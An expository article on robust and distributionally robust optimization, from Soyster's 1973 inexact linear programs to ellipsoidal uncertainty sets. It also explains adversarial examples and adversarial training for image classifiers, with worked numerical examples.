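# From Soyster's inexact linear programming to adversarial training: robust and distributionally robust optimization

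## Linear programs, training losses and adversarial examples

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems whose data are uncertain. Ordinary optimization treats prices, costs and measurements as known and finds the best decision for them. Robust optimization considers a set of possible data, called the uncertainty set, and finds the decision that does best against the worst member of that set. In distributionally robust optimization, the set contains probability distributions and is called the ambiguity set, and the aim is to find the decision that does best on average under the worst distribution in it. A. L. Soyster published the first robust linear program in 1973. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) write in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the idea was then neglected for a long time, until the late 1990s. Researchers have since applied it in engineering,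 finance and machine learning, where it is connected to adversarial training, a method for making neural networks more resistant to manipulated inputs.

### A production plan and its coefficients

A linear program asks for the largest (or smallest) value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Suppose a workshop makes x₁ desks and x₂ shelf units a week. A desk earns $30 and takes 2 hours of labour and 1 sheet of plywood. A shelf unit earns $20 and takes 1 hour and 2 sheets. The workshop has 100 hours and 80 sheets, so its problem is

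maximize 30x₁ + 20x₂
subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 80, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

The best plan is 40 desks and 20 shelf units, for $1,600. It uses every hour and every sheet. This is unsurprising, because if a linear program of this kind has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where some of the constraints hold with equality. With no spare hours, the plan fails if a desk takes even slightly longer than assumed. If a desk really takes 2.1 hours, an increase of 5%, the plan needs 104 hours and the workshop cannot carry it out.

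Real problems have many more coefficients, often stated more precisely than anyone could justify. Lecture slides from Stanford show one constraint of PILOT4, a scheduling problem in a public test library, with coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819. Problems other than linear programs can also be sensitive to small data errors. In *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) studied a portfolio problem with ten risky assets and 300 months of past returns. They computed the portfolios with the smallest probability of a loss at given levels of expected return, then multiplied every past return by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01. The portfolios' loss probability rose by as much as 5–6%. This was a single random trial, though they call the result typical.

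The robust remedy is to require a constraint a·x ≤ b for every coefficient vector a in an uncertainty set U. This is the same as requiring

max over a in U of a·x ≤ b,

so an optimization problem now sits inside the constraint. When the uncertainty affects the objective, the general form is

min over x of max over z in Z of f(x, z),

where x is the decision, z the data and Z the set of possible data. The order matters. The decision comes first, and the worst z may depend on it. The resulting problem is the robust counterpart of the original one. It usually has infinitely many constraints, one for each member of the set, and for convex problems in general there is no efficient way to solve it. Much of the theory therefore looks for sets whose inner maximum has a short formula. Soyster found one for which the robust counterpart is again a linear program.

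### Training losses

Machine learning mostly replaces hard constraints with a sum of penalties. Each of the n training points consists of an input xᵢ (a list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses in an image) and a label yᵢ, here +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b from a weight vector w and a constant b, and uses its sign as the predicted label. The margin of a point is its label times its score. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the score is far from changing sign.

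A training loss turns each prediction into a number that the learner wants to keep small. One could simply count errors, but the count is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary, so it gives an algorithm no slope to follow. Support vector machines, a widely used family of classifiers, use the hinge loss instead:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin).

The hinge loss is convex, zero once the margin reaches 1, and at least 1 on every misclassified point, so its average is never below the error rate. For w = (3, −4), b = 0 and the input x = (1, 0.6) with label +1, the score and margin are both 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so the hinge loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

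Empirical risk minimization chooses the parameters θ (for a linear classifier, w and b) with the smallest average loss on the training data:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

Neural networks train the same way, with many more parameters and usually with the cross-entropy loss, a smooth penalty on the probability the network gives to wrong labels. The robust version lets an adversary add a perturbation δᵢ to each input before the loss is computed, and minimizes the largest average loss the adversary can cause.

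A limit on the total error affects constraints and sums differently. Suppose that the workshop's labour needs and its plywood needs can each run 5% high, but never both in the same week. The plan must work in a week of high labour needs and in a week of high plywood needs, so it must satisfy each constraint at its own worst case, just as if both could run high together. Bertsimas and colleagues give the general rule that the uncertainty in each constraint can be treated separately without changing the problem. In a sum, however, links between the errors matter. If the workshop can cover either shortage for $50, the worst total bill is $50 when the two shortages exclude each other and $100 when they can occur together.

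### The dual-norm identity

For a linear score, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the adversary's problem is to find the largest such change within radius ε. The answer involves the dual norm ‖w‖*, which is by definition the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The proof takes two lines:

1. Every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε equals εu for some u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and every such εu is an allowed δ; moreover w·δ = ε(w·u).
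2. So the maximum of w·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε times the maximum of w·u over ‖u‖ ≤ 1, which is ε‖w‖*.

The ℓ2 norm, ordinary Euclidean length, is its own dual. The best δ of length ε points along w, and the gain is ε‖w‖₂. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets every coordinate move by up to ε regardless of the others. The adversary moves each one in the direction of the sign of its weight and gains ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, the dual of the ℓ∞ norm.

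With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 adversary can change the score by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, using δ = (0.06, −0.08) or its negative. The ℓ∞ adversary can change it by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, using δ = (0.1, −0.1) or its negative. The point x = (1, 0.6) had a margin of 0.6. The ℓ2 attack reduces the margin to 0.1, so the point is still classified correctly, with a hinge loss of 0.9. The ℓ∞ attack moves the point to (0.9, 0.7), where the score is −0.1, the prediction is wrong and the hinge loss is 1.1. In general, the worst hinge loss at a point is max(0, 1 − margin + ε‖w‖*). The identity also applies to linear programs, where the coefficients are perturbed and x is the decision variable. If a row of coefficients a may be off by any δ of norm at most ε, the worst left-hand side is a·x + ε‖x‖*.

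If moving a training point by 0.1 can lower its margin by 0.5, an ℓ2 adversary with a separate budget of 0.1 for each of 100 points can lower the margins by 50 in total. If the points share the budget, so that the lengths of all 100 moves sum to at most 0.1, the adversary can lower the margins by only 0.5 in total. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, objected that earlier robust classifiers used separate budgets, which allow the worst disturbance on many samples at once and so make the solution overly conservative.

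### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it after classifying the original correctly. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one for every sample they tried, usually too small for a person to notice. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy on its training set to zero. The same network made no errors when the distortion was random noise of size 0.1.

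The dual-norm identity explains such a gap, at least in a linear model. Suppose that each of 784 weights is 0.05 or −0.05 and that each pixel may move by 0.1. An adversary who matches the sign of every weight changes the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.14, smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation of adversarial examples on the fact that many tiny changes in high dimensions can add up to one large change in the output.

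They also drew a method of attack from it. Near an input x, a smooth loss is approximately linear in the perturbation:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

The right-hand side is a linear function of δ, so its maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε is ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁, and the adversary reaches it with

δ = ε sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient computation and gives the exact worst case of the linearized loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with loss log(1 + exp(−margin)), it is also exact for the true loss, because that loss depends on the input only through the margin and always rises as the margin falls. Training against the attack therefore minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)). (The formula printed by Goodfellow and colleagues also multiplies the penalty ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which is correct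 only for the label +1.) Because the penalty is inside the loss, its effect fades on points with a large margin, whereas an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁ applies in full however well the model fits.

The attack took little computation. A logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on the perturbed digits at ε = 0.25, and a neural network misclassified 89.4% of digits perturbed at the same radius. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of this kind on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss on perturbed inputs, computing fresh perturbations as the network changed. Its error under attack fell to 17.9%. In a control experiment, training with random noise of up to the same size per pixel left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The protection therefore came from training on perturbations in the worst direction, since random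 ones gave almost none.

Their method has held up better than their explanation, which attributes adversarial examples to linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function within each one. If linearity caused the problem, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. In the experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), they lay in different regions, and the network was more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one. For a network, the fast gradient sign method therefore extrapolates a slope beyond the region where it holds, and the perturbation it finds may raise the loss much less than the worst one would.

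The natural repair is to take smaller steps and compute the slope again after each. Projected gradient descent repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(gᵗ)),

where gᵗ is the gradient at the current point xᵗ, α is a step size and Π moves any point that has left the allowed ball back to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball this only means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. (The procedure climbs the loss; the name refers to descent on its negative.) Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, had already used gradient steps with projection onto a distance limit to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

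Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the repeated attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training in their form solves

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

The learner perturbs each batch of inputs by projected gradient descent, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the case for the method is experimental. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack run on it directly. An ordinarily trained network had dropped from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the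 adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. At large radii, networks trained on one-step perturbations showed no resistance to the multi-step attack.

To test how close projected gradient descent comes to the true inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This is good evidence about what gradient methods can find, but they could still miss a rare, much worse perturbation, so a low loss under this attack does not guarantee robustness.

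### Distance between distributions

In the formula above, every input has its own radius ε. If the adversary instead has one budget shared across all inputs, we must measure how far the whole data set has moved, usually with the Wasserstein distance. If we picture a distribution as piles of sand, a transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each old location to each new one. For an order p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein distance Wₚ is the minimum, over all transport plans, of the p-th root of the average of (distance moved)ᵖ across the sand. For p = ∞, the quantity minimized is the longest distance that any sand travels.

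Put three equal piles at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and let the new distribution have equal piles at 0, 5 and 12. The cheapest plan keeps the order, with moves of 0, 1 and 2:

- W₁ = (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1
- W₂ = √((0 + 1 + 4)/3) ≈ 1.29
- W∞ = 2

Moving 4 to 12 and 10 to 5 instead would give an average distance of 13/3 ≈ 4.33 at p = 1. The Wasserstein distance grows with p in this example, and Kuhn and colleagues prove that it never falls as p rises. A ball of fixed radius around the training data therefore shrinks or stays the same as p increases.

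The order p also determines how unevenly an adversary may distribute its budget. With three equal piles and radius 1, an adversary under W₁ can leave two piles alone and move the third by 3. Under W₂, it can move one whole pile by at most √3 ≈ 1.73. Piles may also split, so for finite p a small part of one can move further. Under W∞ nothing can move by more than 1, and moving one pile less does not let another move further. Adversarial training limits its inputs in the same way, and Staib and Jegelka (2017) proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that it is the case p = ∞ of distributionally robust optimization over a Wasserstein ball.

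## Soyster's linear program with uncertain columns

In the workshop's problem, the row 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100 lists how much labour each product takes, and the column for desks, (2, 1), shows that one desk takes 2 hours of labour and 1 sheet. Soyster's four-page note *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973) put the uncertainty in the columns. Each activity, such as making desks, has a set of possible columns, and a plan is acceptable only if the resources suffice whichever of these columns are the true ones.

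### Adding sets

Let xⱼ ≥ 0 be the level of activity j, for n activities. Soyster specifies a convex activity set Kⱼ for each activity and a convex resource set K, and defines the feasible region as

X = {x : x₁K₁ + x₂K₂ + … + xₙKₙ ⊆ K, xⱼ ≥ 0}.

The problem is to maximize c·x over X. The set xⱼKⱼ consists of all vectors in Kⱼ multiplied by xⱼ, and the plus signs denote addition of sets, where A + B consists of all vectors a + b with a in A and b in B. On a line, the intervals [1, 2] and [3, 5] add up to [4, 7]. In the plane, the sum of two discs is a disc whose centre is the sum of their centres and whose radius is the sum of their radii. The left-hand side therefore contains every total use of resources that plan x might require when each activity's column varies independently. The plan is feasible if all these totals lie in K.

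The region X is convex. For any fixed choice of columns, the average of two feasible plans has a total use equal to the average of their totals. Both totals lie in the convex set K, so their average does too. The problem is therefore a convex program, but it is not yet easy to solve because the containment represents infinitely many inequalities.

### The reduction to an ordinary linear program

Suppose now that K is the set of all vectors v with v ≤ b in every coordinate, so that b lists the available amounts. A plan x ≥ 0 is then feasible if

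x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₙaₙ ≤ b for every choice of a₁ in K₁, …, aₙ in Kₙ.

Assume that the activity sets are bounded, and let a*ᵢⱼ be the supremum (the least upper bound) of the i-th coordinate over all columns in Kⱼ. The infinitely many inequalities are equivalent to one ordinary inequality per resource:

Σⱼ a*ᵢⱼ xⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every i.

A plan x that satisfies these inequalities is feasible for any choice of columns from the activity sets. Each coefficient aᵢⱼ is at most a*ᵢⱼ, and xⱼ ≥ 0, so aᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ a*ᵢⱼxⱼ. Summing over j gives Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ Σⱼ a*ᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ bᵢ.

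For the converse, suppose x is feasible for every choice of columns, and fix a row i. Because the columns vary independently, we can pick from each Kⱼ a column whose i-th coordinate is as close to a*ᵢⱼ as we like, and x must satisfy row i for these columns. Letting the coordinates approach their suprema gives Σⱼ a*ᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ bᵢ. The same argument applies to every other row, possibly with different columns.

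Only the first half of the proof needs x ≥ 0. Suppose a coefficient lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and its variable is −1. It contributes between −1.5 and −0.5 to the row, and the smallest coefficient gives the worst case, −0.5. Substituting the largest would give −1.5 and allow plans that can fail. A variable of either sign can be written as u − v with u, v ≥ 0, using the largest coefficient for u and the smallest for v. The problem is still a linear program, but with more variables. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski set the case of interval uncertainty as an exercise in their textbook *Robust Optimization*, and the answer has 2n nonnegative variables.

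The same argument works for any resource set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. An inequality h·v ≤ β on the total use v becomes Σⱼ sⱼxⱼ ≤ β, where sⱼ is the supremum of h·a over the columns a in Kⱼ.

When K is the set of vectors at most b, the linear program depends on Kⱼ only through its largest value in each coordinate. A disc therefore gives the same program as the square drawn around it, and an ellipsoid gives the same program as the box around it. Secondary accounts differ on whether Soyster's sets were ellipsoids or boxes, but both descriptions lead to the same linear program. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the columns belonged to ellipsoidal sets, but later in the same survey they describe Soyster's model as protection against the case when every parameter can deviate. Mondal and Ojha (2025) repeat the ellipsoidal version in *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization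 Problems*. In the original abstract, Soyster requires only that the sets be convex.

### A two-variable example

Take two activities with nominal columns (2, 1) and (1, 3), profits of 3 and 2, and resources b = (10, 12):

maximize 3x₁ + 2x₂
subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

Both constraints hold with equality at (3.6, 2.8), where the profit is 10.8 + 5.6 = 16.4. The corners (5, 0) and (0, 4) give only 15 and 8.

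Now let each column lie anywhere in a disc of radius 0.5 around its nominal value. The largest coordinates are 2.5 and 1.5 for the first activity and 1.5 and 3.5 for the second, so the constraints become

2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≤ 10, 1.5x₁ + 3.5x₂ ≤ 12.

The solution is x = (34/13, 30/13), or about (2.62, 2.31), and the profit is 162/13 ≈ 12.46. The guarantee lowers the profit by 3.94, or 24% of the nominal profit.

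The first column of this program, (2.5, 1.5), lies at distance √0.5 ≈ 0.71 from (2, 1), outside the disc of radius 0.5, so the activity can never use that much of both resources at once. The program still rules out only plans that could exceed a resource limit. For a plan x, adding the discs gives the possible totals, which form a disc with centre (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂) and radius 0.5(x₁ + x₂). Its largest first coordinate is 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ and its largest second coordinate is 1.5x₁ + 3.5x₂. The disc therefore stays within the limits 10 and 12 exactly when x satisfies the two constraints above.

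At the robust solution the disc has centre (7.54, 9.54) and radius 2.46, so it touches both limits, at different points. Use of the first resource reaches 10 when the true columns are (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 3), and use of the second reaches 12 when they are (2, 1.5) and (1, 3.5). The plan has to stay within each limit in that limit's own worst case, even though the two worst cases never occur together. As a result, at least 1.44 units of the two resources combined go unused whatever the true columns are. Still, any plan with a profit above 12.46 would exceed one of the limits for some possible pair of columns.

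For a ball of radius r in m dimensions, the column of suprema is at distance r√m from the centre, so it lies further out as the number of resources m grows. For an activity that uses 100 resources, it is ten radii from the nominal column, and the reduction is still exact.

### Uncertain profits and the duality claims

Every linear program of this kind has a dual, which assigns a price to each resource. The dual minimizes b·y over prices y ≥ 0, while requiring that the resources used by one unit of each activity cost at least its profit. For any such prices, b·y is an upper bound on the profit of every feasible plan, and for ordinary linear programs the lowest bound equals the highest profit. In the robust example the optimal prices are (15/13, 1/13). At these prices, the resources that one unit of each activity uses in the worst case cost exactly 3 and 2, and the whole stock is worth (150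 + 12)/13 = 162/13, which confirms that 12.46 is optimal.

*A Duality Theory for Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints* (Soyster, 1974) extended this to programs with uncertain profits. The profit vector c may be any member of a convex set C, and the planner maximizes the smallest value of c·x over all c in C. Soyster formulated a dual problem in which any feasible solution gives an upper bound on this guaranteed profit, and an optimal solution reduces the original problem to an ordinary linear program.

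In the example, let the profit vector lie in a disc of radius 0.5 around (3, 2). The smallest profit of a plan x is then 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5‖x‖₂, by the dual-norm identity. The best plan is still (2.62, 2.31), but its guaranteed profit is now only 10.72. The worst profit vector for this plan is about (2.63, 1.67), and an ordinary linear program with those profits has the same solution.

Knowing the worst profit vector is not always enough to identify the plan with the highest guaranteed profit. Suppose the only constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0, and the profits lie anywhere on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The plan (0.5, 0.5) earns 0.5 under every profit vector on the segment, and no plan guarantees more. The matching worst profit vector is (0.5, 0.5), under which every plan with x₁ + x₂ = 1 earns 0.5. One of those plans is (1, 0), which earns nothing if the true profits are (0, 1).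 Falk (1976), in *Exact Solutions of Inexact Linear Programs*, studied this problem of uncertain objectives and gave optimality criteria that characterize the max-min solution, strengthen Soyster's results and are suited to computation.

The duality theory needed corrections. Soyster (1974), in *Erratum*, amended the paper two issues after it appeared. Pomerol (1979), in *Constraint Qualifications for Inexact Linear Programs*, gave two examples showing that Soyster's duality results can fail without further assumptions. Pomerol restored a duality theorem by adding a constraint qualification, a regularity condition on the constraints. The 1973 reduction is unaffected because its proof compares coefficients directly and does not use duality.

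Little work followed for two decades, and most of it concerned duality. Ben-Tal and colleagues knew of only two publications on the subject from that period, Falk's paper and one by C. Singh from 1982. Their count is too low, since it omits Pomerol and other work. *Duality Theory for Generalized Linear Programs with Computational Methods* (Thuente, 1980) showed that the duals of generalized linear programs are a form of inexact linear program and that the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, can solve them. *Connections between generalized, inexact and semi-infinite linear programming* (1989) gave further duality results.

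Column-wise uncertainty later became useful in that theory. A column of the original problem becomes a row of its dual, so column-based uncertainty in one problem is row-based in the other, as Soyster and Murphy (2013) observe in *A unifying framework for duality and modeling in robust linear programs*. Larger coefficients also have opposite effects in the two problems, tightening the planner's limits on resources in the original but making it easier for a set of prices to cover the profits in the dual. Beck and Ben-Tal (2009) summarized the relation in the subtitle of *Duality in robust optimization*, "Primal worst equals dual best".

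### The charge of conservatism

When interest revived in the late 1990s, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, credited Soyster with the only earlier work they knew of in mathematical programming on uncertain constraints that a decision must always satisfy, though they noted that control theorists had already studied the subject in depth. They accepted the need for such constraints, pointing out that a bridge can be severely unstable if its design ignores even small changes in the forces on it. But they called column-wise uncertainty "extremely conservative", because the resulting linear program is the one we would get if every entry of the constraint matrix were as large as it could be.

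Since the reduction is exact, the criticism must concern the model. Soyster's sets can link the coefficients within a column. In the example, an activity that uses the most it can of the first resource uses only its nominal amount of the second. These links do not affect the solution, because each row is tested at its own worst case. Links between coefficients in the same row could help, but those coefficients belong to different activities, and the model cannot link them. It therefore always allows both activities to need their maximum of the first resource at once. Row-wise sets can rule this out, though the robust counterpart is then typically no longer a linear program.

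PILOT4, the linear program from a public test library with the implausibly precise coefficients, shows how far the worst case in a row can exceed the typical one. Ben-Tal and colleagues took the computed optimum and supposed that each uncertain coefficient in one constraint could be wrong by up to 0.1%. If every error goes in the harmful direction, the solution violates the constraint by about 450% of its right-hand side. With independent random errors of at most 0.1%, the violation averaged 125% over 1,000 trials. The worst case is more than three times the average, but even the average violation makes the original solution useless.

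Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also asked whether a robust problem can be worse than every one of the ordinary problems it covers. It can, if the uncertainty links different rows. Their example is

minimize x₁ + x₂
subject to a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0,

where a₁ and a₂ lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and always sum to 2. One of them is therefore at least 1. If it is a₁, the plan (1, 0) works, and otherwise (0, 1) does. Every possible problem has a solution, but no single plan works for all of them. A robust plan would have to satisfy 0.5x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 1. Adding these gives 1.5(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 2, which is impossible when x₁ + x₂ = 1. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that the gap disappears if the uncertainty in each row is independent of the other rows and one bounded set contains the feasible plans of all the possible problems.

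The discs link the two rows, so the two-variable example also has a small gap. A planner who learned the true columns before choosing a plan could always earn at least 12.66, while one who must choose first can guarantee only 12.46. Choosing first therefore accounts for only 0.20 of the 3.94 lost. The other 3.74 is the loss under the least favourable pair of columns, about (2.50, 1.04) and (1.50, 3.04). With that pair, both activities need almost their maximum of the first resource at once, and column sets cannot exclude this coincidence.

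## Ellipsoids and budgets: less conservative uncertainty sets

A model can rule out that coincidence only if its uncertainty set links the coefficients within a row. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski built such models in the late 1990s, and Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues did so independently. Both groups let the coefficients vary within an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball. An ellipsoid inside a box leaves out the corner where every coefficient in a row takes its largest value.

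### The robust counterpart with ellipsoidal rows

In the robust counterpart, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski turn an uncertain objective into a constraint by minimizing an extra variable t and requiring c·x ≤ t for every possible c. Ben-Tal and colleagues add that the planner takes responsibility for the outcome only if the data lie in the uncertainty set.

Suppose a row of coefficients has the form a = ā + Pu, where ā is the nominal row, P is a fixed matrix and u is any vector with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1. The possible rows then form an ellipsoid centred at ā, and the constraint a·x ≤ b must hold for every a in it.

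1. For a given plan x, a·x = ā·x + (Pu)·x = ā·x + u·(Pᵀx).
2. By the dual-norm identity, the largest value of u·(Pᵀx) over the unit ball is ‖Pᵀx‖₂.
3. The infinitely many inequalities therefore reduce to

ā·x + ‖Pᵀx‖₂ ≤ b.

The norm is a safety margin that depends on the plan. For a ball of radius ε, it is ε‖x‖₂. The constraint is convex but not linear. A program with a linear objective and constraints of this form is a conic quadratic program, and interior-point methods solve it with about the same effort as a linear program of similar size. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that the counterpart stays in this class if the set is a bounded intersection of finitely many ellipsoids, under a mild regularity condition. Boxes and other polytopes are special cases of such sets.

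In the two-variable example, let each row, instead of each column, lie anywhere in a disc of radius 0.5 around its nominal value. The robust counterpart is

maximize 3x₁ + 2x₂
subject to 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5‖x‖₂ ≤ 10, x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5‖x‖₂ ≤ 12, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

Both constraints hold with equality at the optimum, about (2.85, 2.43), where the profit is about 13.41. The profit was 12.46 with column discs of the same radius and 16.4 in the nominal problem, so the loss relative to the nominal problem falls from 3.94 to 2.99. Column discs let the first row be anywhere in a square, including the corner (2.5, 1.5). The row disc lies inside this square and excludes that corner. The worst row in the disc for the new plan is about (2.38, 1.32).

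### Links between rows

The robust counterpart enforces each row separately, so links between the uncertain data in different rows do not affect it. This is why Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's two-row example has no robust solution, even though the problem has a solution for every possible value of the data.

Stanford's *Lecture 18* (2025) illustrates the same point with the smaller problem of maximizing x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ ≤ a₁ and x₂ ≤ a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. The robust optimum is 0. The uncertainty set includes a = (0, 0), so a planner who knew the data would also get 0 in the worst case. If a₁ and a₂ must sum to exactly 1, that planner always gets 1, but the robust optimum is still 0.

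We can prove that this gap closes for independent rows and bounded plans by averaging rows. Suppose no plan is robust. Then some finite list of the row inequalities has no common solution, and by Farkas' lemma a weighted sum of them gives a contradiction. If the list contains several versions of the same row, we can replace them with their weighted average, which lies in that row's set because the set is convex. Since the rows are independent, the averaged rows together form one of the possible problems, and the same weights show that it has no solution. So if the counterpart is infeasible, at least one ordinary problem is too. In the example with row discs, the worst possible problem has rows of about (2.38, 1.32) and (1.38, 3.32), and its ordinary optimum is the same 13.41.

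This separation matters most for uncertain right-hand sides, because each row contains only one of them. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2017) points out that limiting their total error has no effect if each can still reach its own worst value. It proposes replacing the separate requirements with one limit on the expected sum of all violations, under the worst distribution in a given set, while the plan must still satisfy the nominal constraints. On some test problems, uncertainty of 1% raised the cost of the standard robust solution by over 4%, while the proposed method removed more than half of the violation for a cost increase of 0.1%. The method suits a planner who can accept small violations, which the robust counterpart rules out.

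### An ellipsoid need not contain the data

Statistics offers one way to choose the ellipsoid. If the coefficients are random, the left-hand side of a constraint has a mean and a standard deviation, and a cautious planner might require

mean + Ω × (standard deviation) ≤ b

for some safety parameter Ω. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, showed that this is exactly the robust counterpart for an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the covariance matrix and whose size is Ω. When the errors are independent, symmetric and bounded, one can use each coefficient's largest error in place of its standard deviation. The probability of a violation is then at most exp(−Ω²/2), so Ω = 3.03 is enough for 1%.

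Independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 coefficients could each add at most 1 to the left-hand side. A box requires a margin of 100, while the ellipsoid with Ω = 3.03 requires 3.03 × √100 = 30.3.

An investment problem from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's paper on linear programs shows how much such an ellipsoid can differ from a list of possible data. Across 150 shares, the nominal value of a dollar after one year rises evenly from about $1.15 for the first share to $1.20 for the last, and the possible error rises from $0.024 to $0.29. Maximizing the nominal return puts all the money in the last share. This policy either lost 9% or gained 49% in their simulations, where each share was equally likely to end at the top or the bottom of its range. With a box as the uncertainty set, the best policy puts everything in the first share and guarantees about 12.7%. With an ellipsoid of size Ω = 1.5,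 the best policy divides the money equally among all 150 shares. Its robust value is 15%, and its average gain in the simulations was about 18%.

The equal division gained at least 11% in all 3,600 simulated years. Some years fell short of 15%, which is possible because the ellipsoid contains none of the simulated returns. Even at Ω = 6, the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome of this kind once there are more than 36 shares, though the chance of a return below the robust value is under one in ten million. The set has to bound the weighted sum of the errors, which it can do without containing the individual error vectors.

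This argument requires the errors to be random, with extreme values rare. Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that the PILOT4 data meet this condition. The problem's true coefficients are fixed but not known exactly, and one can reasonably say only that they lie within certain intervals. The box is easier to justify for such data.

### Ninety test problems

PILOT4 belongs to the NETLIB library. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 of the library's problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. Because the library does not record which coefficients are exact, they treated a coefficient as exact if it was in an equality constraint or was a simple fraction with a denominator up to 100, and as uncertain otherwise.

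They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the ordinary optimal solution still satisfied the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, it violated some constraint by more than 50% of the right-hand side, and in 6 of these by more than 100%. The largest violation, in PILOT4, was 210,000%.

Robust solutions removed the problem, and with uncertainty of 0.1%, none worsened the objective by more than 1%. The loss in the objective grows with the size of the errors. Roos and den Hertog report from the same study that, at 1% uncertainty, the ordinary solutions of 27 problems severely violated at least one constraint, and some robust solutions were up to 10% worse than the nominal optimum.

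Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had suggested in 1998 why protection can worsen the objective so little. Many practical problems have a large set of nearly optimal solutions, and an ordinary algorithm returns one on the edge of this set, where a slight change in the data can make it fail. The robust counterpart picks one further inside. They illustrated this with a bracket made of thin bars, designed to be as rigid as possible under one load. A different force a tenth as large could increase the bracket's compliance, a measure of how far it gives way, more than 3,000-fold. A robust design had a worst compliance of 1.003 under small forces, and under the intended load it was only 0.24% less rigid than the original.

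Ben-Tal and colleagues note that boxes and ellipsoids gave similar results on the NETLIB problems. The PILOT4 constraint with the implausibly precise coefficients suggests why. At the ordinary optimum, only seven of its uncertain coefficients multiply a nonzero variable, and one of these accounts for 51% of the worst-case error, so there is little cancellation. For errors of 0.1%, the box requires a margin of 104.9 at this solution. An ellipsoid with Ω = 3.03 would by itself require about 184, making it more conservative than the box. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski avoided this by combining the ellipsoid with the box.

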